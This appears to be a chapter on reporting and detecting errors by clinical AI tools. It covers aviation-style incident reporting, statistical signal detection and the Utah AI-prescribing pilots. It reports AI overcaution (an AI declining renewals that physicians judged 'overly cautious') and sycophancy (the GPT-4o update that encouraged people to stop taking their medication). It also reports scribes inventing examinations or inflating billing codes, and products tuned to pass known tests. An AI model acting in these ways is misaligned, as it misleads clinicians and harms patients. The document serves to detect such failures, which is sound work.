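Anonymous reporting doesn't fully protect the identities of patients or staff. The US military's system lets staff withhold their names to protect them from retaliation, according to the Defense Health Agency's *Patient Safety Reporting Amazon Web Services* (2026), but it still collects patients' identification numbers and health information. A report of an AI error can also reveal who filed it if it links to a log, because the electronic record shows who opened the note that day. Whoever receives the report therefore has to remove details that identify patients or staff.

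### Seven choices in designing a channel

In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) studied incident reporting in nine US industries, including aviation, nuclear power and health care, and identified seven dimensions on which the systems differ. The table applies these dimensions to the FDA's mandatory rule for medical devices, NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), and the voluntary, blinded reporting that the Joint Commission and CHAI recommend.

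| Dimension | FDA device rule | ASRS | Blinded reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Mainly accountability | Learning | Learning |
| Who reports to whom | Manufacturers, importers and hospitals to a regulator or manufacturer | Anyone in aviation to NASA | Hospitals to an independent organization |
| Type of incident | Safety | Safety | Safety, including biased outputs |
| How close to harm | Deaths, serious injuries and some malfunctions | Hazards and near misses | Near misses and harm |
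| Enforcement | Mandatory | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Anonymity | Regulator knows who reported | Confidential, then NASA removes names | Confidential |
| What follows | Public database, possible regulatory action | Alerts, public database, newsletter | Shared lessons |

What a report should contain and who should receive it depend on each other. Wei and Heim found that reporting systems rarely pursue both learning and accountability, because the two goals call for opposite designs. Doctors won't volunteer their mistakes to someone who might punish them, and regulators can't enforce much using reports with the names removed, so a country that wants both learning and accountability probably needs two systems.

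Reporting systems should accept near misses as well as errors that cause harm. In a hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and less than 1% caused major harm, so a system that accepts only serious harm would miss nearly all incidents. The VA National Center for Patient Safety's *Confidential Reporting Systems* estimates that close calls are three to 300 times as common as adverse events, and says Veterans Affairs hospitals give both the same scrutiny. They could hardly give every slip in an AI draft that much scrutiny, because doctors correct so many. But a wrong dose that reaches a signed note deserves that scrutiny, even if the patient is unharmed.

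A confidential reporting system is usually more useful than an anonymous one because an analyst can phone the reporter. Automatic logs reduce the need for such calls but don't remove it. For example, someone still has to ask the doctor about a note that records an examination that never took place.

### How the Aviation Safety Reporting System works

A hospital that finds a dangerous fault in its AI scribe today is in a similar position to an airline whose crew narrowly missed a mountain in 1974. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control on the approach to Dulles Airport in Virginia and descended too early. The airline told its own pilots but had no system for telling those at other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). Six weeks after the near miss, on December 1, the crew of TWA Flight 514 made the same mistake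 in the same place and hit the mountain, killing everyone on board.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, set up a reporting program in 1975. A former director of the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) told AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, that the FAA's program had received no reports after six months. The airline pilots' union said that the FAA couldn't be the recipient. NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines, took over receiving the reports and opened ASRS in April 1976. A senior FAA official also pushed for strong immunity for people who reported, so it's hard to tell how much of ASRS's later success came from the change of recipient.

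The immunity has limits, which the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out. A pilot who breaks a rule can avoid a fine or a suspended license by meeting four conditions:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It didn't involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
- The FAA hasn't found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
- The pilot sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of becoming aware of it.

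The FAA can still find that the pilot broke the rule, but it can't use the report as evidence unless the report concerns a crime or an accident. NASA passes those reports on with the names included.

According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts screen each of the other reports within five working days. The staff are experienced pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics, and they may phone the reporter to clarify something. They then remove everything that could identify anyone, send back the time-stamped strip of the form with the reporter's name as proof of filing, and destroy the original. The most useful reports go into a public database.

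If a report describes a hazard, ASRS alerts an organization that can do something about it. After one alert about confusing taxiway markings, for example, Los Angeles airport said it would enlarge a painted "X" and move it closer to the runway. ASRS cannot make anyone act. By April 2026 it had received over 2.3 million reports and issued over 8,150 alerts, or about one for every 280 reports. NASA also says the reports contributed to several changes in how crews work, including the "sterile cockpit" rule of 1981, which limits crews to essential tasks at critical stages of a flight.

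### What medicine copied, and why the results differed

The closest medical copy of NASA's aviation reporting system is the Patient Safety Reporting System, which NASA developed with the Department of Veterans Affairs. According to NASA's *What is the PSRS?*, hospital staff send their reports to NASA, where an analyst may call them before returning the part of the form that carries their name. NASA then sends out bulletins about serious problems without naming the source. The system never became medicine's main reporting system. In 2026, NASA's *Patient Safety Reporting System* website marked the entry for requesting report forms "under revision".

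Most hospitals copied aviation's reporting form but did not have an independent body receive the reports. *Pathway to Excellence Designation, Nurse Work Environment, and Hospital Quality and Safety* cites research in which staff feared repercussions because their own leaders reviewed most reports. Pilots had objected to a similar arrangement in 1975. According to the paper, health care has also often put collecting reports ahead of learning from them.

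England's experience shows that collecting reports isn't enough. *A Safety-II Perspective on Organisational Learning in Healthcare Organisations* reports that England's earlier national database, which began in 2003, had gathered over 4 million reports when ASRS held about 1.25 million. The paper finds a lack of evidence that care became safer. ASRS had fewer reports, but it had specialists to read them and a routine for telling the right people.

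The immunity also suits pilots better than doctors. Pilots worry about losing their licenses, which the FAA can promise not to take away. Doctors may worry more about lawsuits or their employers, and neither NASA nor a medical regulator can promise what patients or employers will do. In a survey that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they'd be more likely to report if the law protected their reports from discovery in court. But the protection that patient safety organizations already offer hasn't led physicians to report often, so their survey answers may not predict what they'll do.

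Sending reports to an independent body doesn't guarantee success either. NASA runs a similar system for US railroads, but only 23 of about 800 companies joined, and some of those later left because they thought the system didn't work.

Comparing the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) with medical reporting systems is a little unfair, because ASRS accepts accident reports only to pass them on, while medical systems also have to handle injuries and deaths. The evidence that ASRS prevents accidents is largely a list of changes it contributed to, and NASA says the number of accidents prevented is unknowable.

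For AI errors, the aviation model seems best suited to mistakes that someone catches before they hurt a patient. The FAA lets organizations send copies of reports from their internal systems to ASRS. A hospital could likewise send copies of any reports that involve AI to a similar system, so clinicians wouldn't need to file a second report.

### Mandatory reporting, voluntary reporting or both?

*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024), published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), recommends combining three kinds of reporting. Organizations would have to report certain incidents, professionals could report others voluntarily, and members of the public would have their own route. All three would use common definitions under a federal framework. Dixon and Frase argue that each kind of reporting leaves gaps when used alone.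 One of their examples is health care, where relying on voluntary reports left incidents out and produced data that analysts couldn't compare.

There is some evidence that reporting mandates change behaviour. Wei and Heim cite a study of state laws that require companies to report data breaches to the state's attorney general. Identity theft complaints fell by an average of 10.1%, possibly because the laws deterred careless practices.

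But a mandate needs a clear threshold, and it is rarely easy to set one for AI errors. If the law required a report whenever AI "contributed to" a serious injury, a vendor could argue that the doctor should have caught the mistake. Similarly, when US rules were vague about which documents on defects carmakers had to hand over, carmakers denied that the defects existed or affected safety, and one later recalled cars for the problem in question. Companies that fear lawsuits may also keep fewer records, which would be especially damaging for AI because the records are most of the evidence. A reporting mandate might therefore need to include a duty to keep logs.

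The Joint Commission and CHAI prefer voluntary reporting, so that hospitals can learn from one another without new regulation. But a voluntary system lets the organizations with the most to hide stay out, as most railroads did. The Joint Commission and CHAI guidance is written for hospitals, while much of the evidence about an AI error belongs to the vendor. Even if ten hospitals accurately reported the same fault, an analyst would still not know which software update caused it.

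A mix of mandatory and voluntary reporting seems better than either alone. Vendors and hospitals should have to report deaths and serious injuries that may involve AI, whether or not the tool is legally a medical device, and vendors should have to keep the relevant logs. Clinicians could voluntarily report everything else to an independent organization. In aviation, similarly, airlines must report certain accidents, and pilots may report other problems to NASA.

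A mixture of recipients could easily confuse clinicians, who already have several places to send a report. US companies face at least 45 federal requirements for reporting cybersecurity incidents across 22 agencies, and the overlap makes the data hard to combine. The Coast Guard's National Response Center avoids this problem by taking all reports of oil spills, railroad accidents and other emergencies at a single point and passing each one to the right agency.

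For AI errors, that single reporting point should probably be in a system clinicians already use. In a European poll about faulty consumer products, 81% of people who had a problem told the shop or service provider, 26% told the manufacturer and only 10% told a public authority. Clinicians may likewise use the hospital's form or the button beside the AI's output. Software could then send copies of the report to the vendor, the independent recipient and, where the law requires it, the regulator.

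Patients also need a way to report errors, because several groups can each know part of what happened. In the FAA's database of collisions between aircraft and wildlife, for example, air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports and added details to another 7% from other sources. Similarly, a patient might be the only person who knows that the doctor never examined their feet.

### Who can investigate when the vendor holds the logs?

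To investigate the colleague's report about "daily", someone would need the recording and a record of the scribe's internal steps, which are probably on the vendor's servers. The vendor's engineers could look for the cause, but they would be judging their own product.

The hospital can see only what its contract allows. The Joint Commission and CHAI advise hospitals to reserve the right to audit whether vendors are following the agreement on using and protecting data. That right wouldn't necessarily let the hospital find out why a note was wrong, so the contract would also have to entitle it to the logs for any error it reports.

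A hospital that keeps its own logs depends less on the vendor. In Bern, Noori and colleagues used such logs to find a fault that nobody at the bedside could have seen. The model's risk estimate fell as the time since a patient's last laboratory test rose from under two hours to over 22, even in patients who deteriorated within the next eight hours. This may be because doctors order fewer tests for patients who seem well, and the model learned to associate a lack of tests with lower risk. The team included a doctor from that unit's department, so it probably had better access to the model than most customers would. A vendor can also withhold the internal steps, because MedLog makes that field optional.

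The FDA can question manufacturers about medical devices, but probably not about an AI scribe that only drafts notes. Dixon and Frase want an independent agency to investigate serious AI incidents, as the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) does for plane crashes. The NTSB can't regulate or fine anyone, and it lets outside experts and the companies involved take part in its investigations. According to Wei and Heim, companies are more willing to cooperate because taking part gives them access to information about the incident.

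An AI vendor may have less to gain from cooperating with an investigation, since it already has the logs, and developers have been reluctant to share data about their models. An agency that investigates AI errors would therefore need the legal power to demand records. It would also have to choose its cases, because it couldn't investigate every wrong dose in an AI-written draft.

Investigators can learn a good deal without seeing inside the model. They could ask the vendor to run the saved recording through the same version of the scribe again. One correct result wouldn't prove much, because a language model can produce different text from the same input. If the scribe writes "daily" in 10% of attempts at this recording, a single rerun has a 90% chance of looking fine. With 29 independent reruns, the chance of seeing the error at least once is

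$1 - (1 - 0.1)^{29} \approx 0.95$

or 95%. The investigators could then remove the background noise, or have two people speak in turn instead of at once, and see whether the error becomes rarer.

All of this is possible only if the vendor can still run the old version. Many AI products are built on another company's language model, and that company may have since withdrawn the model. If so, the recording and the draft would still prove that the scribe got the dose wrong, but nobody could measure how often it would have made the same mistake.

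## How can reports give early warning of an alignment failure?

Rerunning a recording 29 times for every report of a wrong dose would take too much work, so someone first has to work out which reports belong together and whether there are more of them than usual. Drug regulators have long done this with reports of side effects, and their methods would also work on reports about AI. These methods can detect a possible problem, but investigators need further checks to tell whether the AI has the wrong objective.

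### Comparing shares of reports

The *proportional reporting ratio* (PRR) is useful when nobody knows how often people used a product. It divides the share of one product's reports that concern a particular problem by the same share for other products. For AI, the "product" can be one version of the software.

Suppose staff have filed 40 reports about the new version of a scribe, 12 of them about wrong doses. They have filed 400 reports about other versions, 30 of them about doses. The ratio is

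$\text{PRR} = \frac{12/40}{30/400} = \frac{0.30}{0.075} = 4$

so dose errors take up four times as large a share of the new version's reports. With numbers this small the ratio is uncertain, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2.2 to 7.2.

Researchers usually set several thresholds, so that two or three odd reports don't raise an alarm. *Oritavancin safety*, a study of an antibiotic, required at least three reports, a PRR of at least 2 and a chi-squared value of at least 4, among other criteria. Chi-squared measures how far the counts are from those expected if the shares were equal. In the scribe example it is about 21, and the new version would easily meet all three thresholds.

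The European Medicines Agency (EMA) chose the PRR to screen its database of drug reactions. In a draft guideline, EMA (2006) called the results "signals of disproportionate reporting". This cautious term is apt because the ratio for one kind of error can rise even when those errors haven't become more common. Suppose staff used the new version for a tenth as many visits as the others, so that the old rates would produce 3 reports about doses and 37 about everything else. If the update fixes the formatting and the other reports fall from 37 to 7, doses make up 3 of 10 reports and the ratio is again 4. The ratio can also miss an increase in errors, since it would stay at 1 if an update doubled every kind of error.

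*Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems*, a review, describes these analyses as useful for quickly finding rare and unpredictable reactions, especially if experts also read the individual reports. But they can't measure risk, and the review criticizes the many published studies that use them to infer causes or calculate how often reactions happen. Researchers have also tried the approach on medical devices. In *Signal detection of adverse events in medical devices using natural language processing*, Kelly, Stanford and colleagues (2026) combined it with automated text analysis of reports about pelvic mesh, a surgical implant.

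### Comparing rates, and looking more than once

A hospital that knows how many visits a scribe recorded can test the rate of reports directly. Suppose 2 dose reports per 10,000 visits are usual, and 9 arrive in the 10,000 visits after an update. If nothing had changed, the chance of 9 or more would be

$1 - \sum_{k=0}^{8} \frac{e^{-2}\,2^k}{k!} \approx 0.0002$

or about 1 in 4,000. This assumes that the reports are independent of each other. If one annoyed doctor filed six of the nine, the result means much less, so the safety office should also count how many different people reported.

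The calculation also assumes that the office tests once, whereas a real office would probably look every week. If it tested each week's reports separately and raised an alarm at any result with a 5% chance, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year could reach

$1 - 0.95^{52} \approx 0.93$

or 93%. After a few false alarms, people would stop responding.

A *sequential test* solves this by setting a threshold that allows for every look. One type works like a bet against the claim that nothing has changed. The office starts with an imaginary stake of 1. Each report triples the stake and each visit shrinks it by 0.04%, which makes the bet fair if the usual rate still holds. After *k* reports and *v* visits, the stake is about

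$3^k \times e^{-4v/10{,}000}$

If nothing has changed, the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however often the office checks it. If the nine reports arrive at even intervals, the stake passes 20 at the fifth report, after about 5,600 visits, so the office would get its warning in little more than half the time.

An office that watches for eight kinds of error needs a higher threshold, because each kind adds another chance of a false alarm. Raising the threshold eightfold, from 20 to 160, is enough. The alarm would then come at the eighth report, three reports later than if the office watched for only one kind.

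### Aggregated individual reporting

*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to evaluate an AI system using reports from individuals. Jessica Dai also led the study of UCSF's scribe comments. In the scheme, people who use the system, or whom it affects, report particular experiences with it. An administrator combines the reports over time to learn how the system behaves, and acts when certain results appear.

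In one example, a hospital collects clinicians' comments about an AI scribe, along with the scribe's drafts and the clinicians' edits. The hospital might look for a pattern of errors with drugs that patients take on a schedule, such as "daily" written instead of "weekly". It would then tell the vendor what it found and advise its clinicians on using the scribe.

Many reporting systems handle complaints only one at a time. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau passes each complaint to the bank concerned, which must reply, but Dai, Raji and colleagues know of no enforcement that followed from a pattern in the complaints. A vendor that answers each comment about its AI scribe but never compares them is also handling complaints one at a time. The US database of vaccine reactions, in contrast, exists to find patterns across reports.

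Who runs the reporting system matters too. A vendor knows when it updated the software and can repair it, but can also ignore or hide the results. A hospital can change how its staff use the tool. An outside organization can apply public or legal pressure, but knows little beyond what the reports contain, and may run out of money.

#### Which patients does the AI fail?

Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, give a statistical method for finding groups that a system harms more than others. The method flags a group if its share of the reports is more than a chosen multiple of its share of the system's users. The test is sequential, meaning it can be repeated as reports arrive, and it corrects for the number of groups tested.

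For example, suppose Spanish-speaking patients make up 20% of a scribe's visits but 35% of the reports of wrong doses, which is 1.75 times their share. They may suffer more errors, or their errors may lead to reports more often. If the administrator is willing to assume that their errors are at most 1.25 times as likely as the average error to produce a report, then their risk is at least

$\frac{1.75}{1.25} = 1.4$

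times the average. The data can't show whether 1.25 is right, so the administrator needs other evidence, such as a check of some unreported visits. The method also fails quietly when a harmed group reports less. If a group suffers twice the average rate of errors but reports each one half as often, its share of reports looks normal.

Dai, Gradu and colleagues tried the method on old reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, after COVID-19 vaccination. It flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 34 to 111 reports, depending on the type of test and the threshold. Those reports had all arrived by April 20, 2021, before the studies that confirmed the risk to young men. But the researchers already knew that myocarditis was the reaction to look for.

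Nobody appears to have published a live trial of either the PRR or a sequential test on reports about clinical AI. The UCSF study came closest, but it sorted its comments after the fact. For Dai, Huang and colleagues, an automated system that finds safety signals as they arise is still a long-term goal.

### Pooling reports from many hospitals

No test can work if a hospital receives almost no reports. Suppose a scribe makes a dangerous error in 1 of 5,000 visits and clinicians report 2% of those errors. A hospital with 50,000 visits a year would have ten errors, and

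$50{,}000 \times \frac{1}{5{,}000} \times 0.02 = 0.2$

reports, or one every five years. Fifty such hospitals would have 500 errors and ten reports between them. If each hospital kept its reports to itself, there would be about a 41% chance that none of them received even two in the same year. An analyst who saw all ten would have nearly one a month.

The ten reports help only if they name the same product, and preferably the version. If the vendor updates its scribe every three months, the analyst would have only two or three reports per version. The vendor could combine the reports most easily, since the hospitals are all its customers. Hospitals that want to combine reports without the vendor have to deal with separate data systems and privacy rules, which *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) names among the obstacles to monitoring AI across organizations.

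Pooling reports can also hide a local problem. If noise in one clinic causes all of a hospital's dose errors, the average across fifty hospitals may still look normal, so the analyst should test each hospital's figures as well as the total.

### Patterns that suggest a wrong objective

If an AI scribe's errors come only from mishearing, they should go in many directions. If they mostly lean in a direction its developers might have rewarded during training, the training objective may be the cause.

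Billing is a good place to look, because a vendor can sell a scribe on the extra revenue it brings. Suppose clinicians report 20 visits for which the scribe suggested the wrong billing code, and 17 of the codes were too high. If errors in both directions were equally likely, the chance of 17 or more would be

$\frac{1140 + 190 + 20 + 1}{2^{20}} \approx 0.0013$

or about 1 in 800. Some physicians in the UCSF survey did describe invented billing details, though Dai, Huang and colleagues don't say whether these raised or lowered the bill.

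Reported errors that mostly go in one direction may not indicate an alignment failure, even when chance is ruled out. Doctors may be more likely to report billing codes that are too high than ones that are too low, because overcharging can look like fraud. A lack of skill can also produce errors in one direction. An AI scribe that confuses "weekly" with "daily" may nearly always write "daily" because patients take more drugs daily, even though no developer would reward that mistake.

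Reports may also show that a chatbot's wrong answers keep matching the clinician's first guess. The chatbot could be sycophantic, or the cases could mislead people and software alike. Testers can check by giving the chatbot the same case several times and changing only the guess. If the answer follows the guess, the difficulty of the case can't be the whole reason.

Errors that begin with a new version are also informative. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and users began to complain online that it agreed with almost anything. According to Dai, Raji and colleagues, it validated conspiracy theories and encouraged people to stop taking their medication. OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later. The company's own tests had not identified the problem, so users' complaints were essential to finding it.

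That case had both features, since the errors leaned towards agreement and increased with one update. It was also unusually easy to detect, because the behaviour affected many kinds of users and led to funny or shocking posts. An AI scribe that slightly exaggerates the length of each visit would not lead to such posts.

Later versions can provide further evidence. If a scribe's new model mishears fewer drug names but suggests just as many inflated billing codes, better skill has fixed only the first problem. Analysts should compare error rates between versions rather than rely on the proportional reporting ratio (PRR), because the PRR for billing would rise as other complaints disappeared, even if billing errors were no more common.

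| Pattern in the reports | Another possible explanation | A check |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong billing codes are mostly too high | Doctors report overcharging more readily | Auditors code a random sample of visits |
| Wrong answers match the clinician's first guess | The case misleads everyone | Repeat the case with a different guess |
| Notes record normal examinations that doctors deny doing | The model can't tell silence from an examination | Test it on visits with no examination and an option to write "not documented" |
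| Errors begin with a new version | The hospital changed its microphones or templates | Run old recordings through both versions |

Unlike a single report of a wrong code, a pattern that remains after these checks would justify asking the vendor what the training rewarded. It still doesn't prove that the training rewarded the wrong thing.

### When the counts mislead

A few people can supply most of the reports, as they did at UCSF. This is a particular problem if a hospital introduces a new version of the AI in one department first. If cardiologists get the update first and complain more than nurses, the new version will look worse. Comparing the versions within each department would mostly avoid this.

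Publicity can create a signal without any new errors. Suppose a newspaper reports that a scribe gets doses wrong, and clinicians start to report 6% of such errors instead of 2%. The fifty hospitals would then have 30 reports a year instead of 10. The PRR would rise too, because the article is about doses. *Signals of disproportionate reporting of events supposedly attributable to COVID-19 vaccines*, a Brazilian study, tried to limit this effect by requiring at least three reports of each event. That seems a weak defence, since publicity can easily produce three. Checking when the errors happened would be better. If many of the new reports describe visits from before the update, the article is a more likely cause than the update.

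*Do No Harm?* (2026) examined custom medical chatbots in OpenAI's online store and found that user feedback reflected how active a chatbot was, not how accurate it was, so popularity can't replace evidence of accuracy.

The most serious limit is that some failures, such as a falsely low sepsis score, produce no reports. A sequential test would not raise an alarm for them, and a hospital could mistake the lack of an alarm for a sign that the AI is working well.

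### Looking for errors without waiting for reports

Random chart review works best for errors that are common but hard to notice. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one example, reviewers need to check about

$n \approx \frac{3}{\text{error rate}}$

notes. That is 300 notes for an error in 1 of 100, but 15,000 for an error in 1 of 5,000. At five minutes a note, the first would take 25 hours and the second 1,250. Reviewers also need something to compare the note with. To find foot examinations that never happened, they might have to ask the doctor or patient the same day.

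A *planted test case* is one where the testers already know the right answer. For example, they could act out a visit in which nobody examines the patient's feet, and see whether the scribe records an examination anyway. Testers can design these cases to target failures that look plausible in a real note. They can also vary one detail at a time, such as the clinician's guess.

Hospitals can also plant errors to measure what share of errors staff report. If a hospital puts 60 errors into notes about fictitious patients during a training exercise and staff report three, the reporting rate is about 5%. At that rate, 12 reports from real visits would suggest about 240 errors. This estimate is very rough, because three out of 60 is consistent with reporting rates from about 1% to 14%, which would put the total anywhere from about 90 errors to more than 1,100. Staff may also be more alert in an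 exercise than in a clinic.

MedStar's planned tests would repeat such simulations regularly. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* compares this kind of monitoring to the routine quality control of imaging equipment. Unlike reports, this monitoring lets a hospital test a new version before using it with patients. But a vendor that knows the test cases can tune its product to pass them, so the hospital needs to keep some cases secret and replace them from time to time.

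A hospital with 100 AI tools can't easily design a separate test for each. *Large language models require a new form of oversight* (2025) proposes monitoring the abilities that tools share. For instance, an ambient scribe and a program that writes discharge summaries both summarize. If one starts leaving out allergies after a change to the underlying model, the hospital should check the other. The proposed measures include automated scoring, experts' ratings and how much clinicians edit the text.

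Language models could also review far more notes than people can. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) recommends first running such a reviewer in "silent mode", in which it assesses real cases but clinicians don't see the results and care doesn't change. People can then compare its verdicts with their own. The reviewer needs this check because it can drift or make errors itself, and if it shares the scribe's bias toward complete-looking notes, it may approve the false examinations.

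### Staged physician review in Utah

Utah is trying another active method, in which physicians check all of an AI's decisions at first and fewer later. In October 2026, the state approved an AI from Nolla Health to write initial prescriptions for acne (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). The AI can prescribe only approved topical treatments, and it doesn't treat severe acne.

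A physician must approve each prescription for the first 100 patients, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). In the next stage, which covers 500 patients, the AI prescribes by itself and a physician reviews its decisions daily. After that, physicians review a sample every week until the pilot ends in October 2027.

The design limits harm while nobody knows how often the AI makes errors, but 100 patients are too few to reliably reveal a rare one. If the AI made a dangerous choice for 1 patient in 500, the first stage would have only an 18% chance of including such a case. In the last stage, physicians who checked 20 prescriptions a week would need 25 weeks on average to come across one. At that stage, patient complaints might give an earlier warning.

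Another Utah pilot sets a standard for moving from one stage to the next. Physicians must review in advance the first 250 requests handled by Legion, a company whose AI renews prescriptions, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. If they agree with more than 98% of the AI's decisions, they review another 1,000 afterwards, and agreement must exceed 99% before reviews change to monthly random samples. An AI whose decisions physicians would reject 3% of the time has about a 13% chance of passing the first stage by luck, but almost no chance of passing the second. Legion must also send the state monthly figures on agreement, complaints and harm.

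#### Results from the renewal pilot

The first published results come from Doctronic, a company whose AI renews prescriptions for 191 common drugs. In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. When a physician asked for more information, a second physician reviewed the case. At least one physician approved 97% of the recommended renewals.

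The 97% figure is biased in the AI's favor. The second physician saw only cases in which the first had not approved the renewal, so the second review could raise the agreement rate but not lower it. Also sending some of the approved renewals to a second physician would show how many of those approvals were mistakes. The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, though the state has started an independent review.

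The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status report from about three months into Doctronic's pilot, said that neither the company nor the public had reported any serious safety incident. Doctronic rated its AI's disagreements with physicians as minor-to-moderate risk at most. Outside testers found possible weaknesses when users tried to mislead the system. The office thought it was too early to draw firm conclusions.

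In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter of concern about the pilot, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), and the board called for its immediate suspension. The American College of Physicians objected that agreement between the AI and its reviewers doesn't by itself show that the AI is safe. It pointed out that a refill request can be a chance to notice that a patient is getting worse. This objection is strong because the reviewers judged each renewal on the information that the AI had gathered. If the AI never asked about a new symptom, the reviewers could agree with it completely and still be wrong.

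Descriptions of the next phase also differ. Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* described a review of the next 1,000 patients after the fact, while Fierce Healthcare later reported that the company would check a 10% sample. If an error occurs in 1 of 200 cases, a review of all 1,000 would have a 99% chance of including at least one case with the error, while a review of 100 would have a 39% chance. The advocacy group Public Citizen criticizes this kind of reduction in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026), warning that human review becomes occasional instead of continuous.

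The pilot also shows how a wrong objective could develop. Doctronic's AI declined to recommend renewal in 28% of cases, and physicians thought it "overly cautious" in 31% of those they assessed. The company says it can "tune the system" to approve more, which may help patients who need their drugs. But patients who are refused a renewal are more likely to complain than those who get one they shouldn't have, so a company that tunes its AI in response to complaints could gradually teach it to approve too many. To notice this, the state would need separate counts of wrong approvals and wrong refusals for each version, because a single agreement rate could stay the same while wrong approvals replaced wrong refusals.
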